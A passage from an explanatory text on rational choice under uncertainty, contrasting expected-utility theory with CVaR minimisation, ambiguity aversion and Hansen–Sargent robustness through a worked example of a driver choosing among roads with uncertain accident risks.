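Under expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, none of these adjustments is justified. If the costs measure everything that matters, including the dislike of large losses, and the posterior over models reflects everything the planner knows, the best plan is the one with the lowest expected cost, averaged over outcomes and models. If an accident is worse than its assigned cost of 100, the planner should raise that figure. Minimising CVaR as well would count the same harm twice. The household's reward function in the savings simulation already builds in this kind of caution by heavily penalising very low spending.

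A sound posterior also removes the optimiser's curse. The planner uses the data to choose a plan, but the posterior already accounts for them, so given the data, the expected true cost of any plan, including the chosen one, equals its posterior average. If the driver starts with a uniform prior, five accidents in 100 trips give an average accident probability of 6/102, or 0.059. The short road's expected cost is then 15.3, so the driver should take it over either alternative.

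One reply is that the argument assumes a posterior that includes the true model, which planners usually lack. Many systems plan with a single fitted model and have no posterior, and others may have left the true model out of theirs. A defender of expected utility can answer that the planner should put such doubts into the prior, for example by giving some probability to a dangerous winter. That is good advice when someone can identify the doubt and estimate its probability.

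Another reply is that a rational planner need not have a single probability for everything. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theory, a decision-maker may hold a set of probabilities and judge each plan by its worst expected result over the set. This attitude is called ambiguity aversion. In the earlier example, two roads have accident probabilities of 0.01 and 0.09, and the driver doesn't know which is which. Tossing a coin to choose a road gives an accident probability of 0.05 whichever road is more dangerous. An expected-utility driver who considers both cases equally likely sees no benefit in tossing the coin. An ambiguity-averse driver prefers to toss it because doing so lowers the worst expected cost from 18.1 to 14.5.

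In 2001 Hansen and Sargent proposed a version in which the decision-maker considers every model, not just those in a fixed set, but applies a penalty that grows with a model's KL divergence from a reference model. Later work by Maccheroni and colleagues, described in the survey, combined both theories in one framework. By the dual representations, a planner who minimises CVaR behaves like Gilboa and Schmeidler's decision-maker, and one who minimises entropic risk behaves like Hansen and Sargent's.

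This defends caution in general, but not any particular α. Ambiguity aversion justifies preparing for models that the planner takes seriously, whereas CVaR's set of models follows from α alone. With five accidents in 100 trips, neither ambiguity aversion nor expected utility supports the detour, because an accident probability of 0.444 is implausible. The two theories lead to different choices about the long road. An ambiguity-averse driver who considers probabilities up to 0.113 compares 20.2 with 16 and takes it, while an expected-utility driver compares 15.3 with 16 and does not. By the expected-utility driver's estimate, taking the long road is worse by 0.7 per trip.
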